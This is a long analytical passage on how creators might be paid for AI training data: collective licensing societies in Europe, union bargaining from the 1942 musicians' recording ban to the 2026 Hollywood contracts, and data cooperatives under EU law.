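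GEMA's fee applies to the music that a model generates for the German market, wherever the model was trained. A developer that trains in a country with looser copyright law therefore still needs the licence to serve German customers. GEMA justifies this approach with research suggesting that training data remains embedded in the trained model.

The model's other component covers later use of the song outside the AI service. If a shop plays AI-generated background music or a streaming platform hosts it, GEMA wants the writers of the original works to earn at least as much as they would from a song written by humans. Stim's share also covers this later use, but Stim relies on the AI company to collect the money, while GEMA wants to license the shop or platform.

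GEMA names no licensee in its account of its licensing model, and it has been suing the obvious potential licensees, including OpenAI, so thirty per cent is an asking price. A court could make that figure more credible by basing damages on what a licence would have cost.

### The British licence for text

In Britain, the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS) represents writers, Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) represents publishers, and the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA) sells licences on behalf of both. In April 2025, ALCS and PLS agreed that the CLA should develop a collective licence for generative AI. According to ALPSP's *PLS and ALCS agree to development of pioneering CLA generative AI licence* (2025), the licence was for rightsholders who cannot negotiate directly with developers.

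Developers tend to skip small rights holders. Serena Dederding of the CLA told a UK parliamentary committee that direct deals tend to be between larger AI developers and larger publishers and media organisations. The CLA therefore presents its licence as a complement to direct deals. A publisher with a valuable list can still license it directly, while a poet with two short books can join the collective licence.

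The CLA planned to launch its licence in the third quarter of 2025, and Dederding was still promising a launch within the next year when she gave evidence. CLA's *AI training licensing for businesses* has since announced the launch of a voluntary licence for training, fine-tuning and retrieval. The licence offers buyers indemnity protection, which could be worth more to a cautious company than any particular book. The CLA does not seem to have named a buyer. PLS's *IPG Autumn Conference 2026* (2026) reports $3.2 billion in known AI data licensing revenue since 2023 and describes collective licensing as "a possible route", although it also calls on the sector to show governments that the model already works.

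The text societies have made more progress in licensing employees to paste articles into chatbots at work than in licensing AI development. The CLA added this workplace use to its ordinary business licence in May 2025. In June 2026 it agreed with Australia's Copyright Agency that each could license the other's works for workplace prompts. The Copyright Agency is only now consulting its members on licences for developing AI models (Copyright Agency, 2026). Workplace licences are easier to sell because the customers already pay for a photocopying licence and only need an extra clause, whereas AI developers are not used to buying such licences.

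### News publishers acting together

News publishers are used to competing and have few collecting societies of their own, so they are building new ones. The organisation behind Really Simple Licensing runs one called the RSL Collective, which a publisher can join by ticking a box in the file that lists its terms for bots. The collective would sell AI companies one blanket licence, at a single price, for all its members' content. Members could add or remove articles at any time and opt out of a licence with a particular company.

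According to the Reuters Institute, the collective has about 1,500 members, including the *Guardian*, the Associated Press, People Inc., Reddit and Wikipedia. Members were still reviewing its licensing plan, which was not yet active. Several of them already sell individual licences, so it is unclear what they would leave for the collective to sell. In Britain, the BBC, the *Financial Times* and the *Guardian* founded a looser coalition called SPUR, which writes shared standards for dealing with AI companies but leaves each member to make its own deals.

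Denmark has gone furthest with collective licensing. Since 2021, almost its entire news industry, including the public broadcaster, has negotiated through one body, the Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation (DPCMO). Google, Bing and three smaller search engines have signed interim agreements to pay for the snippets they show, though DPCMO and Google still disagree about the final price. ProRata, an AI search company, has agreed to build a Danish chatbot that draws only on licensed content.

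The large AI developers have not signed. Karen Rønde, DPCMO's chief executive, says that OpenAI and Google (for Gemini) do not dispute having trained on Danish journalism but will not pay for it. She would rather sign commercial deals, but several companies declined to take part in voluntary mediation or arbitration, and DPCMO has now sued OpenAI.

Danish publishers have given up potential income by staying united. No Danish news organisation has a deal with OpenAI, which elsewhere tends to sign the largest publisher. A big Copenhagen paper might be earning millions by now if it had signed its own deal. If the lawsuit succeeds, the small papers will gain along with the big ones, but if it fails, the big papers will have lost years of income. Denmark's news industry is small enough for all its editors to meet in one room, and few other national industries are likely to stay united for that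 long.

### Covering people who never joined

Every licence so far covers only the works of people who signed up. *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training*, a two-part analysis published by the legal publisher Wolters Kluwer, describes this as the basic weakness of the voluntary model. Small and independent creators are the least likely to know about a scheme or have time to join it, so the catalogue stays incomplete, and a developer that buys the licence can still be sued by creators outside it.

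Under extended collective licensing, a society that represents many owners of a certain kind of work negotiates a licence, and the law extends it to all other owners of that kind of work, including people who have never heard of the society. Owners outside the society can claim their share of the money and can opt out. The Nordic countries have long relied on this system for mass uses, such as putting museum and library collections online. Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets any member state adopt it for uses where getting permission from each owner is "typically onerous and impractical".

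In December 2025 the Danish culture ministry approved the first extended collective licence to cover AI use, for Tekst & Node, a society for text and sheet music. Foged (2026) explains in *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* that the licence lets schools, public institutions and companies use literary works in AI tools internally, but does not let a developer train a commercial chatbot.

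The Danish licence still shows how the system would interact with the EU's mining exception. Under the exception, companies can mine a Danish novelist's books for free unless she reserves her rights. If she reserves them but stays in the extended licence, Tekst & Node's customers can use her books on fixed terms and she is entitled to a share of the fee. If she also opts out of the extended licence, they need her own permission. Many Danish rights owners have already reserved their rights, some on the advice of the music society Koda and the publishers' association.

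The double opt-out is a serious obstacle to extended licences for training. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis, a national scheme can't override an EU exception, so an extended licence would apply only to works whose owners had validly reserved their rights. The licence would also apply in only one country, so a developer might need one for each of the 27 member states. And a licence that covered only copying would leave the developer liable if its model later reproduced a passage word for word.

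Spain was the first EU country to propose an extended licence designed for generative AI. It published a draft decree in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after strong opposition from authors' organisations. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its owner had opted out, but included no method for removing the work from a model already on sale.

The Wolters Kluwer analysis concludes that extended licensing might be the most balanced compromise but would need an EU-wide law. It prefers voluntary contracts made through shared digital infrastructure, modelled on the systems that auction online advertising. This approach is close to the machine-readable licensing that defenders of individual deals favour.

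### Who has bought a licence

The table lists the collective AI licences on offer and the developers that have taken them up.

| Society | What it offers | Price | Developers known to have signed for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stim, Sweden | Training on approved songs, and use of the songs the model generates | Upfront payment, fees and a revenue share; rates not announced | Songfox |
| GEMA, Germany | Training, generated music and its later use | 30% of net income, with a minimum | None known |
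| CLA, Britain | Training, fine-tuning and retrieval on text | Not announced | None known |
| RSL Collective | All members' web content | One price for everything | None; licence not yet active |
| DPCMO, Denmark | Danish journalism | Negotiated | None; search engines pay for snippets |
| Tekst & Node, Denmark | Literary works in schools' and companies' internal AI tools | Fixed terms | Not for sale for training |

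Buyers are also scarce outside Europe. APRA AMCOS, which collects for songwriters in Australia and New Zealand, told an Australian parliamentary committee in September 2026 that no major AI platform had asked to license copyright material in the country in four years. According to MLex, a legal news service that saw the Council of the EU's *Summary of Member States’ contributions to the Policy questionnaire* (2025), CMOs seldom license works for AI training in the EU, and most respondents blamed developers for being unwilling to negotiate.

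Both pieces of evidence come largely from the sellers. National societies informed many of the governments' answers, and APRA AMCOS is lobbying for stronger rules. "No one has asked" is a weaker claim than "no one would buy at a reasonable price". Still, a developer could easily refute the Australian claim by producing a single request, and the Europeans report the same experience. Developers do pay for some licences. Wolters Kluwer's analysis cites a count of more than 79 individual deals between March 2023 and February 2025. But developers have paid for large catalogues with one owner and mostly ignored pools of small ones.

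APRA AMCOS disagrees with a critic of collective licensing. Its chief executive, Dean Ormston, told a Senate inquiry that collective licensing deals were everyday business for a society that had already dealt with photocopying and file sharing. "What's missing is a phone call," he said, as The Music Network reported. *The certainty AI companies want is called a licence* was the society's response to the parliamentary committee's finding that creators must keep control of their work.

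Merges's condition seems to explain developers' silence better than any flaw in the licences. Bars pay for music because they know a society can sue them and win. A developer that believes training is lawful, or that trains its models abroad, has little to fear from an Australian songwriter and so no reason to ask for a licence. The societies' plans are mostly attempts to change that belief. GEMA sues and ties its fee to the German market. NOPA's *Submission to the European Commission* (2026), from the Norwegian association of composers and lyricists, calls the opt-out ineffective and asks for transparency rules that authorities can enforce. An expert group for the Danish Ministry of Culture wants the EU to replace the opt-out with an opt-in, which would require the owner's explicit consent. In March 2026 the European Parliament urged the Commission to support collective agreements in each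 sector and to presume infringement by developers that don't disclose what they trained on. The Commission does not have to accept any of these proposals.

If those efforts fail, collective licences may sell mainly to small companies like Songfox that want to advertise that their training data is licensed, and that market would be small.

### Charging for what the law already allows

Other critics think the societies' licences cover too much. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026), a legal adviser at the Finnish finance ministry, asks whether Nordic CMOs comply with the EU's 2014 directive on collective rights management, which obliges them to negotiate licences in good faith. The paper accepts that an AI company needs permission before its outputs can include protected works. But nobody needs permission for a use that clearly falls under a copyright exception. If a society's licence covers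 such uses, its customers may be paying for something the law already lets them do for free.

Suppose a Finnish company has lawful access to 1,000 articles and wants to mine them, and authors have reserved their rights in only 400. The mining exception covers the other 600, so a licence that charges for all 1,000 makes the company pay for two and a half times as many articles as it needs to. A customer without a copyright lawyer might never notice. Wyber, of the campaign group Knowledge Rights 21, makes the related complaint in *Apply AI?* (2026) that researchers and businesses with lawful access to material may face another licence, another payment or a contractual ban when they want to use AI on it.

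The five Nordic music societies answer that developing or selling any AI model involves acts that need a licence, at every stage from data collection onwards. Stim's *Position on licensing of generative AI*, which sets out this view, includes text and data mining "if and to the extent it applies". This wording leaves open that some of that stage may need no licence, which is part of Still's point.

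A stronger answer is that many owners have opted out of the exception. Where songwriters and publishers have reserved their rights, as many in Denmark have, developers need the licence the society sells. Foged reads the Danish licence as covering both works whose owners have opted out and uses that fall partly outside the exception. That defence holds only if the society checks which works carry a valid reservation, which is hard without an agreed standard for what counts as valid.

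Stim also argues that it is charging for more than training, because a service makes protected works available again when it generates music, and that music then earns money on streaming platforms. It says writers should share in the income from each stage. Still would presumably agree about outputs that contain recognisable parts of a song. But most generated songs do not copy any particular one, and a writer's exclusive right covers her melody and words, not the general style that a model picks up from thousands of works.

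The EU's Court of Justice could settle much of this, but perhaps not soon. In his opinion of November 2026, Szpunar accepted that training involves copying protected works. He thought the mining exception could cover this copying without conflicting with the works' normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudicing their owners. That supports Still's premise for every work whose owner has not opted out. But he advised the court not to answer the question in that case, so the societies can keep charging for training while the law remains unclear.

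## The case for union bargaining

The main argument for paying contributors through unions is that employees can strike whether or not they own a copyright. A collecting society can license only what its members own, and a session violinist usually owns no rights in the records she plays on. In the 1940s the American Federation of Musicians (AFM), the union for instrumental players in the United States and Canada, made record companies pay a fee on the records they sold by refusing to record. If a strike produces a contract, the union can often enforce it through arbitration, a private hearing that ends in a binding ruling, so no member has to pay for a lawsuit. The contract also covers people who would never get round to joining a collecting society.

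### The recording bans

Radio stations and jukeboxes were replacing live bands with records, and a musician earned nothing more when a station played a record she had made. The union wanted to restrict this, but a 1940 court ruling ended musicians' control over a record once the company had sold it. The union then turned to the companies that made the records, as Mars (2016), in *The Silence Was Deafening*, recounts. (Mars is a lawyer for the union's New York branch.)

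James Petrillo, the union's president, told the companies in June 1942 that members would make no more records after 1 August. The following February he offered to end the ban in return for a fee on each record, which would go into a fund for unemployed musicians. The companies refused to pay for musicians they had never employed.

Leiter (1953), in *The Musicians and Petrillo*, describes how that refusal collapsed. The ban did the companies little harm at first. They had stockpiled recordings, they could reissue old ones, and a wartime shortage of shellac already limited how many records they could press. But their stockpiles did not include songs written after the ban began. Decca signed in September 1943 and was soon recording almost all the new tunes. Columbia and RCA Victor held out for another 14 months, until the violinist Jascha Heifetz ended his exclusive arrangement with RCA Victor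 to record for Decca and other artists looked likely to follow.

The companies could not simply hire other musicians, because almost all professionals belonged to the union and it could expel anyone who recorded. Expelled musicians would lose the theatre and club work from which most musicians earned their living. Britain's musicians' union blocked exports of records to the United States. When companies recorded singers over choirs that imitated a band, Petrillo warned the singers to stop. A few bootleg records appeared under names like Peter Piper.

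The law also protected the strike, even though 73% of Americans polled by Gallup wanted the government to take legal action against Petrillo. The Justice Department sued under antitrust law and lost, because the courts considered the ban a labour dispute. Petrillo later ignored an order from the National War Labor Board and a personal request from President Roosevelt.

The fee ranged from a quarter of a cent on a 35-cent record to five cents on a two-dollar one, or about 0.7% to 2.5% of the price. About 600 companies eventually agreed to pay it. The fund collected more than $4.5 million and paid for nearly 19,000 free performances in schools, veterans' hospitals and other institutions. Hollywood unions wanted something similar. According to Motion Picture Herald (1944), the stage employees' union had asked producers for 5% of its members' payroll.

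In 1947 Congress passed the Taft–Hartley Act, which stopped unions from controlling such funds alone. The musicians stopped recording again on 1 January 1948. This time the companies had enough recordings in reserve to last several years, though they lacked new hits. Imported and bootleg records were also weakening the union's position. The two sides settled that December on a similar fee, paid into a fund run by an independent trustee. The fund still pays for free concerts.

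The musicians who gave up recording work got little of this money. Berliner (2016), writing as a session player in *Another Take on James Petrillo*, calls Petrillo their enemy. Most of the fund went to part-time musicians in small towns, and Berliner cites a 1956 magazine report that it had paid 179,000 people an average of $11.60 each the year before. Recording musicians in Los Angeles sued the union and set up a rival one. In 1961 the AFM agreed that half the money should go to the people who had played on the records. A payment for training data raises the same problem, because the people whose work is in the data may not be the ones who lose jobs to the model.

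A union today would find some of these conditions hard to reproduce. Taft–Hartley banned the closed shop, under which employers agreed to hire only union members. More importantly, record buyers wanted new songs, whereas old films and articles are still useful for training AI, and their owners can license them during a strike. A strike would put more pressure on a developer that needs this week's news than on one that needs a large quantity of good prose.

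### What the Hollywood contracts cover

Film and television contracts have separate rules for several uses of AI, which are easy to confuse. One use is licensing performances to train AI models. Another is making a *digital replica*, which copies a particular performer's face or voice so that she appears in a scene she never acted. A third is creating a *synthetic performer*, an AI-generated character that looks human but resembles no identifiable person. The unions have won much stronger terms on replicas than on training.

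Hollywood's writers struck for 148 days in 2023, and its actors struck that year too. Afterwards SAG-AFTRA, the American union for screen actors and other performers, told its members that no Hollywood guild had won a right of consent to AI training. The Writers Guild of America had reserved the right to argue that training on its members' scripts breached its contract or the law. SAG-AFTRA kept the same right without writing it into the contract. Part of the difficulty was that American employers must bargain over wages, hours and working conditions but can decline to discuss other subjects, and it was unclear which uses of AI they had to bargain over.

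Before the 2026 talks, the Writers Guild of America's negotiators wanted writers to be paid residuals (payments for the reuse of their work) when AI output drew on work the guild covers, according to The A.V. Club's *The WGA wants residuals for writers*. They did not get this. Under the new contract, which runs until May 2030, a studio must notify the guild in writing when it licenses writers' work to train a commercial generative AI system, according to the guild's summary. The guild can then request a discussion of the licence, including any payment to writers. The studio does not have to agree to pay anything, and neither the guild nor the writer can block the licence.

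Notice of a licence still helps the Writers Guild, which kept its 2023 protections, because a union that knows about a licence is in a much better position to claim that it breaches the contract. But a threat to strike can win only so much at once, and the writers seem to have used theirs mainly for health insurance. The guild's health fund was in trouble, and the new contract should bring it at least $321 million in additional contributions. Negotiations with the AMPTP, the studios' bargaining body, took three weeks, according to TheWrap's *Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*. About 90% of those voting approved the deal, though Screen Daily put turnout at 4,738, against roughly 9,000 after the 2023 strike.

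The actors' 2026 agreement has a similar training clause, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A studio must notify the union if an unaffiliated company pays the studio to use performances to train a generative AI system that is "public-facing" and commercially available. If the union asks, the studio must meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any", subject to confidentiality agreements. A studio would not have to notify the union under this clause if it trained a model only for its own staff or gave a developer its films for free.

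The clauses on replicas and synthetic performers are far more demanding. A studio that uses a replica it did not make must now pay at least a day performer's rate, and residuals where a live performance would earn them. From July 2027, studios will need consent to dub a performer into another language with a replica. They also agreed not to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value" to the production. If they break that promise, the union can go to arbitration and seek damages greater than the wages a human would have earned. During a strike, studios cannot use replicas in place of performers who could refuse the work, which protects the union's ability to strike.

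SAG-AFTRA members approved the contract with 91.42% of the vote (SAG-AFTRA, *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension*, 2026). *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (Dalton, 2026) reports that only about 19% of eligible members voted and that a strike had never looked likely.

Directors may have slightly better wording. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract*, a report on the Directors Guild of America's 2026 deal, describes a duty to meet the guild over training licences and to bargain about any compensation due to members. A duty to bargain is normally stronger than a duty to discuss, but the report also calls the term consistent with the other two guilds' agreements. The guild's own highlights, in *DGA National Board Unanimously Approves Tentative New Agreement* (2026), omit the term but mention directors' control over AI-generated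 footage and an employer-funded training programme.

The studios refused to share revenue from public-facing AI models. According to TheWrap's *DGA Unveils New Labor Contract Details*, insiders said the studios had not yet worked out how to make money from AI licensing and did not want to bargain over hypothetical deals. Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI had collapsed earlier in the year, when OpenAI shut down its video generator Sora. The studios' argument is reasonable, but a promise to share hypothetical income would cost them nothing today, so their refusal suggests they think the income may become real. American union contracts usually forbid strikes while they are in force. If a studio licenses its whole library in 2027, the guilds may have to wait until 2030 to strike over the money.

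SAG-AFTRA won much more from advertisers than from studios. It says its 2025 commercials contracts ban training AI on performers' data without their consent. The contracts also require consent to create a replica, and using one costs one and a half times the normal session fee plus the usual payments for holding and running the advertisement. Advertisers probably found it easier than studios did to concede consent to training, because old commercials are worth much less than old films.

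| Contract | Training | Other AI terms |
|---|---|---|
| Writers Guild, 2026–30 | Written notice of licences to train commercial systems; the guild can request a discussion of payment | 2023 protections continue |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2023 | No express term; the union reserved its rights | Consent to replicas; notice and bargaining over synthetic performers |
| SAG-AFTRA film and television, 2026–30 | Written notice of paid licences to unaffiliated companies; a meeting on request | Minimum pay for replicas made elsewhere; limits on synthetic performers |
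| SAG-AFTRA commercials, 2025 | Performer's consent | Consent to replicas; 1.5 times the session fee |
| Directors Guild, 2026–30 | A meeting, and bargaining over any compensation due | Director controls AI-generated footage |

### A share of the licence fee

The journalists at *Le Monde* won 25% of its AI licence revenue, while none of the Hollywood guilds won a fixed share. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the *Le Monde* arrangement a notable exception. If a newspaper with 400 journalists earned €8 million a year from AI licences and divided a 25% share equally, each journalist would get €5,000 a year without having to own any copyright, prove that a model had learned from her articles, or negotiate for herself.

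The law also helped the journalists. The EU's 2019 copyright directive entitles them to an appropriate share of what press publishers earn when online services use their publications. Legislators had search engines and news aggregators in mind, and how far this right extends to AI training is not settled. But a French union can at least start from the principle that some of the money belongs to its members, which an American newsroom union has to establish first.

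The American Federation of Musicians (AFM) is trying to establish in court that record labels must pay musicians when they license recordings for AI training. Its contract with the major labels has a "new use" clause, which the union reads as requiring a label to notify it and pay the musicians when a recording is used for a purpose the contract doesn't cover. According to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner*, the union claims that licensing recordings to Suno and Udio for training is a new use, and that the contract covers thousands of the recordings involved. The union's *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026) alleges that its members received neither compensation nor credit. Warner has promised its artists and songwriters a share of its Suno income, but that promise doesn't cover session players who recorded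 for a flat fee.

The labels reply that the clause has no pay scale for AI, so the union should raise the matter in contract talks instead of suing (Houghton, 2026, *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*). This doesn't seem a strong answer to the duty to notify, because a clause written for uses that nobody foresaw could hardly have listed a price for each. It is a better answer on payment, because a court might find that the labels owe the musicians a negotiation rather than a particular sum. In mid-September 2026 the judge was still considering the labels' motion to dismiss. If the case goes ahead, the labels may have to disclose their AI licences and which recordings they handed over, the kind of information the Hollywood guilds now expect to receive by written notice.

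The union is pursuing the same goal in bargaining and was due to resume talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records on 3 November, according to the American Federation of Musicians' campaign site, *Human Made Human Paid* (2026). Labor Heritage Foundation's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) lists its demands, which include payment from the labels' licensing deals and a right for musicians to refuse AI training. The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid* (2026) raises the broader question of whether a label that owns a recording may bargain away interests that belong to the individual performers. A right to refuse goes further than the *Le Monde* deal, which gives journalists a share of the money. A label could pay musicians 25% and still license everything, but if each of twelve players on a record could refuse, the label might have to track down all twelve.

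### Employers and AI developers

Unions bargain with employers, but the companies that train AI models mostly do not employ the people whose work they use. Reporters at the *New York Times* can strike against the *Times* but not against OpenAI. SAG-AFTRA acknowledged this limit when it explained that it had not sought a ban on AI because it cannot control companies it has no bargaining relationship with. American law also restricts secondary boycotts, in which a union puts pressure on one company in order to hurt another.

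A union can therefore win only a share of what the employer collects, so its bargaining over training depends on whether the employer can sell a licence and whether it will share the proceeds. If a developer scrapes a newspaper's site and a court rules that the copying is fair use, the newspaper gets no fee and its journalists' 25% share is worth nothing.

Defenders of union bargaining can point out that the musicians of 1942 had the same problem. Radio stations were taking much of their work and the courts would not let them control the records, so they collected from the record companies instead. This worked because record companies had a product to sell and could easily add a fee of a cent or two. But Leiter notes that the price of records did not rise, so stations went on playing them as before, and that in winning the fund the union abandoned its aim of keeping records off the air. A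 share of AI licence fees would similarly pay contributors something without limiting training.

Contract obligations can also pass to the next owner of the work. Under SAG-AFTRA's 2026 agreement, a studio that transfers a digital replica to another company stays responsible for the performer's protections, unless the union approves the new owner's finances and that owner commits in writing to the same terms, including arbitration. A union could ask for the same rule in training licences, so that a studio could license its films only to developers that had accepted the union's terms. Developers would then have direct obligations to performers they had never employed. The studios have accepted this rule for replicas but not, so far, for training. One reason may be that a replica represents one identifiable person, whereas a training licence might cover thousands of performers in hundreds of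 films, and the studio would have to include its obligations to all of them in the deal.

A few employers are also AI developers. Amazon makes films under the Hollywood contracts and trains its own models, so the guilds can threaten to strike against a company that wants the data. But the 2026 actors' agreement requires studios to notify the union only of licences with unaffiliated companies. If Amazon's film studio gave the company's AI division access to its films, it would not have to tell the union under this clause. The guild would have been better off with a rule that covered training by anyone, including the studio's affiliates.

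Union bargaining leaves out many contributors. Forum posters have no employer to strike against, and freelance writers who set prices together may break competition law. Even inside a union, members may disagree about who should get the money. The archive a studio licenses contains decades of work by people who have retired or died, while the members who vote on the contract are mostly looking for their next job. They may reasonably prefer health insurance or limits on synthetic performers to a payment for old films. The Los Angeles musicians' revolt in the 1950s was about much the same conflict.

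### People hired to make training data

The people who label data and the experts who write examples for AI labs are in some ways better placed to bargain than screenwriters, because they can still withhold what they sell. Labs commission this work partly because they can't scrape it. There is also a lot of money in the business. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's annual revenue at $450 million.

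Organising has brought modest results. In May 2023 more than 150 workers in Nairobi, most of whom had worked for outsourcing firms, voted to form a union. They had moderated content or labelled data for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT. In the United States, people who rated Google search results through the contractor Appen campaigned with the Alphabet Workers Union and won a rise to as much as $14.50 an hour in early 2023, still below the $15 minimum Google had announced for its contractors' staff. In 2025 another contractor, GlobalLogic, laid off more than 200 people who had been rating and improving Google's AI answers, during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google said GlobalLogic was their employer.

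These workers were bargaining over wages, job security and conditions, not a continuing payment for what a model learned from them. Bargaining over wages is sensible because the developer pays when it gets the work, and nobody has to trace a label's influence on a model later. But the employer is again not the developer, so a contractor that raises its rates may lose the account to a cheaper one, possibly in another country. The musicians of 1942 avoided this problem because every company in the business needed the same union's members, and the British union closed off the most obvious foreign source.

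An annotator who draws boxes around cars is easy to replace, so an effective strike would have to include most of the people who can do the same work, across several contractors and countries. Radiologists who can write good examples about ambiguous scans are much scarcer, and an AI lab would quickly notice if twenty of them stopped work. But most of them work from home for a few hours a week under confidentiality agreements, and they may not know who the others are.

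## The case for data cooperatives

Patients whose scans help train a diagnostic model usually own no copyright in them and have no employer to strike against over their use. Drivers whose phones record their routes are in much the same position. Supporters propose data cooperatives for people like these. Members pool their records, so a developer that wants any of the records has to deal with all the members together.

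### From data as labour to bargaining over information

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, compares two ways of thinking about the data people produce online. Technology companies treat it as capital, a by-product of a free service that belongs to whoever collects it. If it were treated as work instead, users would earn something for it and have a reason to supply better data, for instance by labelling their photos carefully. But a few very large buyers already get the data free, so one remedy the paper considers is a union of data workers.

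*Radical Markets* (2018), by the law professor Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl, developed the idea of a strike by users of a social network. Users are both the network's customers and its source of data, so if they stopped using it for a week, the company would lose advertising income as well as data.

A strike needs someone to call it and negotiate its end. In *A Blueprint for a Better Digital Society* (2018), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and Weyl proposed "mediators of individual data", or MIDs, for this job. A MID would negotiate royalties or wages for its members, owe them a duty of loyalty, and read the contracts they don't have time to read.

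Vincent and colleagues revived the idea in 2025 for journalists, researchers and artists as well as ordinary users. They mainly worry that AI will concentrate wealth and power in a few companies, and they see payment partly as a way to prevent that. Prewitt, one of the three, works at RadicalxChange, which Weyl founded.

The case for data cooperatives starts from the low price of anything that is cheap to copy. Copyright, secrecy or the difficulty of using the material can keep the price up. For example, a 20-year archive of engineers' arguments about pumps was always public, but few people had the time to extract the useful parts.

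AI then removes much of that difficulty. Anyone can now get the lessons out of the archive, and the companies with the most capital can do the most with them. The paper predicts that producers will respond by publishing less and keeping more secret, and that volunteers will stop contributing once they conclude that their work mainly enriches private firms. These predictions rest more on theory than on measurement, and the paper plays down the fact that AI also makes information cheaper to produce. A reporter who can search 10,000 court records in an afternoon may keep reporting even if her work sells for less.

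The next step is to create an intermediary. At present, information is either controlled by one company or public, and the best-funded developers gain most from what is public. Vincent and colleagues propose a third option, in which trusted representatives hold data for large groups of producers and release it gradually, with conditions. A buyer that cannot get the data elsewhere then has to pay. The argument depends most on this step, which fails if the data has already leaked or if something similar is available free. Vincent and colleagues acknowledge this when they urge producers to distribute their work in ways that stop developers from training on it indirectly.

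Last, the representatives have to be trustworthy. Vincent and colleagues expect them to care about their members' well-being and the survival of a culture as well as revenue, but this is a hope about how they will be governed. Recording musicians sued their own union over the musicians' recording fund, which is a reason for caution. Vincent and colleagues also ask regulators for a safe harbour from antitrust law, because producers might otherwise be afraid to organise.

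### How a cooperative would run

Vincent writes in Data Leverage Newsletter's *Almost Everybody -- Including Both Data Creators and AI Companies -- Stands to Benefit* that joining a data cooperative should be easier than signing up to most websites. A member creates an account and perhaps installs an app or browser extension that collects her data. The cooperative records what each member has supplied. It can store the data on its own servers or leave it where it is and control access.

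Suppose 5,000 people with diabetes pool the readings from their glucose monitors. A company developing a model to predict dangerous lows wants to license them, and so does an insurer. The members, with one vote each, accept the company and refuse the insurer. The cooperative then has to decide whether any members who object to the company's licence can withhold their own readings. Letting them do so respects their wishes but shrinks the pool. The choice is harder with genetic data, because one member's genome reveals a good deal about her sister's.

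The cooperative then has to let the buyer test the data without giving it away, an old problem in selling information. Jia and colleagues suggest a sandbox, a controlled setting in which small models train on samples of a dataset. The gain in the models' performance gives an estimate of what the full dataset would add to a larger model, so the buyer learns roughly what the data is worth without getting a copy to keep. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open problem how well such estimates carry over to other kinds of data and larger models.

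Vincent recommends standard contract templates, so that a small cooperative doesn't have to pay a lawyer to draft one from scratch. The templates would state whether the buyer may use the data for training, retrieval or evaluation, whether the buyer may train other models on the outputs, how the buyer credits contributors, and how either side can end the deal. He also advises cooperatives to sell a continuing flow of data where they can. Revoking data that a model has already learned from is difficult, but the cooperative can stop future deliveries.

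If the diabetes licence brings in $500,000 a year and the cooperative spends $200,000 on staff, servers and lawyers, it can pay its members the remaining $300,000, or $60 each. It could instead pay by the day. If half the members wore their monitors all year and the other half for only 30 days, the first group would get about $111 each and the second about $9. Paying by the day rewards members for supplying more data, whether or not the extra data is useful. The members could also vote to spend the whole sum on diabetes research.

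Jia and colleagues propose replacing fixed membership with software that regroups contributors for each task, testing which combination of datasets most improves a given model. A developer working on night driving might get taxi drivers' dashcam footage combined with cyclists' helmet videos, which no cooperative of drivers could have offered. But people grouped by software for one sale have never met or voted on anything, so it is hard to imagine them refusing a buyer together.

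### Trusts, data unions and token pools

People use "data cooperative" loosely for several arrangements that differ in who is in charge. In a data trust, trustees control the data and owe a legal duty to the people it came from, who may not get a vote. A commercial data union is usually an app run by a company that sells its users' data and gives them a share of the income. A token-based pool, often called a data DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation), issues digital tokens to people who upload data. The tokens carry votes, and holders can usually sell them.

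| Form | Who decides on uses | How contributors earn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data cooperative | Members, normally with one vote each | By a rule the members choose, which may be nothing | MIDATA, Switzerland |
| Data trust | Trustees, for the contributors' benefit | As the trust's terms provide | A dataset of British choral singing |
| Commercial data union | The company | A share of sales that the company sets | Swash |
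| Token-based pool | Token holders, often in proportion to their tokens | Tokens whose price goes up and down | Reddit Data DAO |

Who controls a data pool matters most when interests diverge. An investor who buys a third of a pool's tokens without contributing any data can vote for a quick sale on poor terms. In a cooperative where each member has one vote, she would have to persuade other members. Users of a commercial data union who object can only leave, and the data they already contributed may remain in the pool.

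### What European law provides

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 is unusual in naming data cooperatives. It regulates data intermediation services, which connect people and companies that have data with those that want to use it. Article 10, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, lists the services of data cooperatives as one kind. A cooperative's members must be individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized firms. Its main purpose must be to help them exercise their rights, discuss which uses suit them and negotiate terms before they give permission.

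The cooperative cannot give that permission on its members' behalf for personal data. According to the Act's recitals, on EUR-Lex, rights under the GDPR belong to the individual, who cannot waive them. If the diabetes cooperative votes 4,000 to 1,000 for a deal, the 1,000 can still refuse, and any of the 4,000 who consented can withdraw their consent later. This protects members from being bound by the majority, but it also makes the cooperative a less reliable seller than a union, whose contract covers everyone in the workplace.

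An intermediary must also stay neutral. It may not use the data for its own purposes, must operate through a separate legal entity, and owes a fiduciary duty to the individuals it represents. Once it has notified the authority in one member state, it can work throughout the EU. RadicalxChange's *Sectoral Data Bargaining* proposes that some intermediaries build their own models from members' data, which under the Act would require another company. The Act excludes services that focus on copyright-protected content, so a cooperative of novelists licensing their books would not qualify.

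Only 27 organisations have registered, against an expected 100 to 150, according to SealMetrics, a web analytics vendor. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would repeal the Act, move what remains into another law and make the regime voluntary, with a trust-mark for organisations that want one. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise draft from May 2026, states that the existing rules are too strict for providers to find a sustainable way of making money. It would require "functional separation" inside one organisation instead of a separate legal entity, keep a single EU register and let governments fund intermediaries. The regime would still exclude services whose main purpose is to deal in copyright-protected content.

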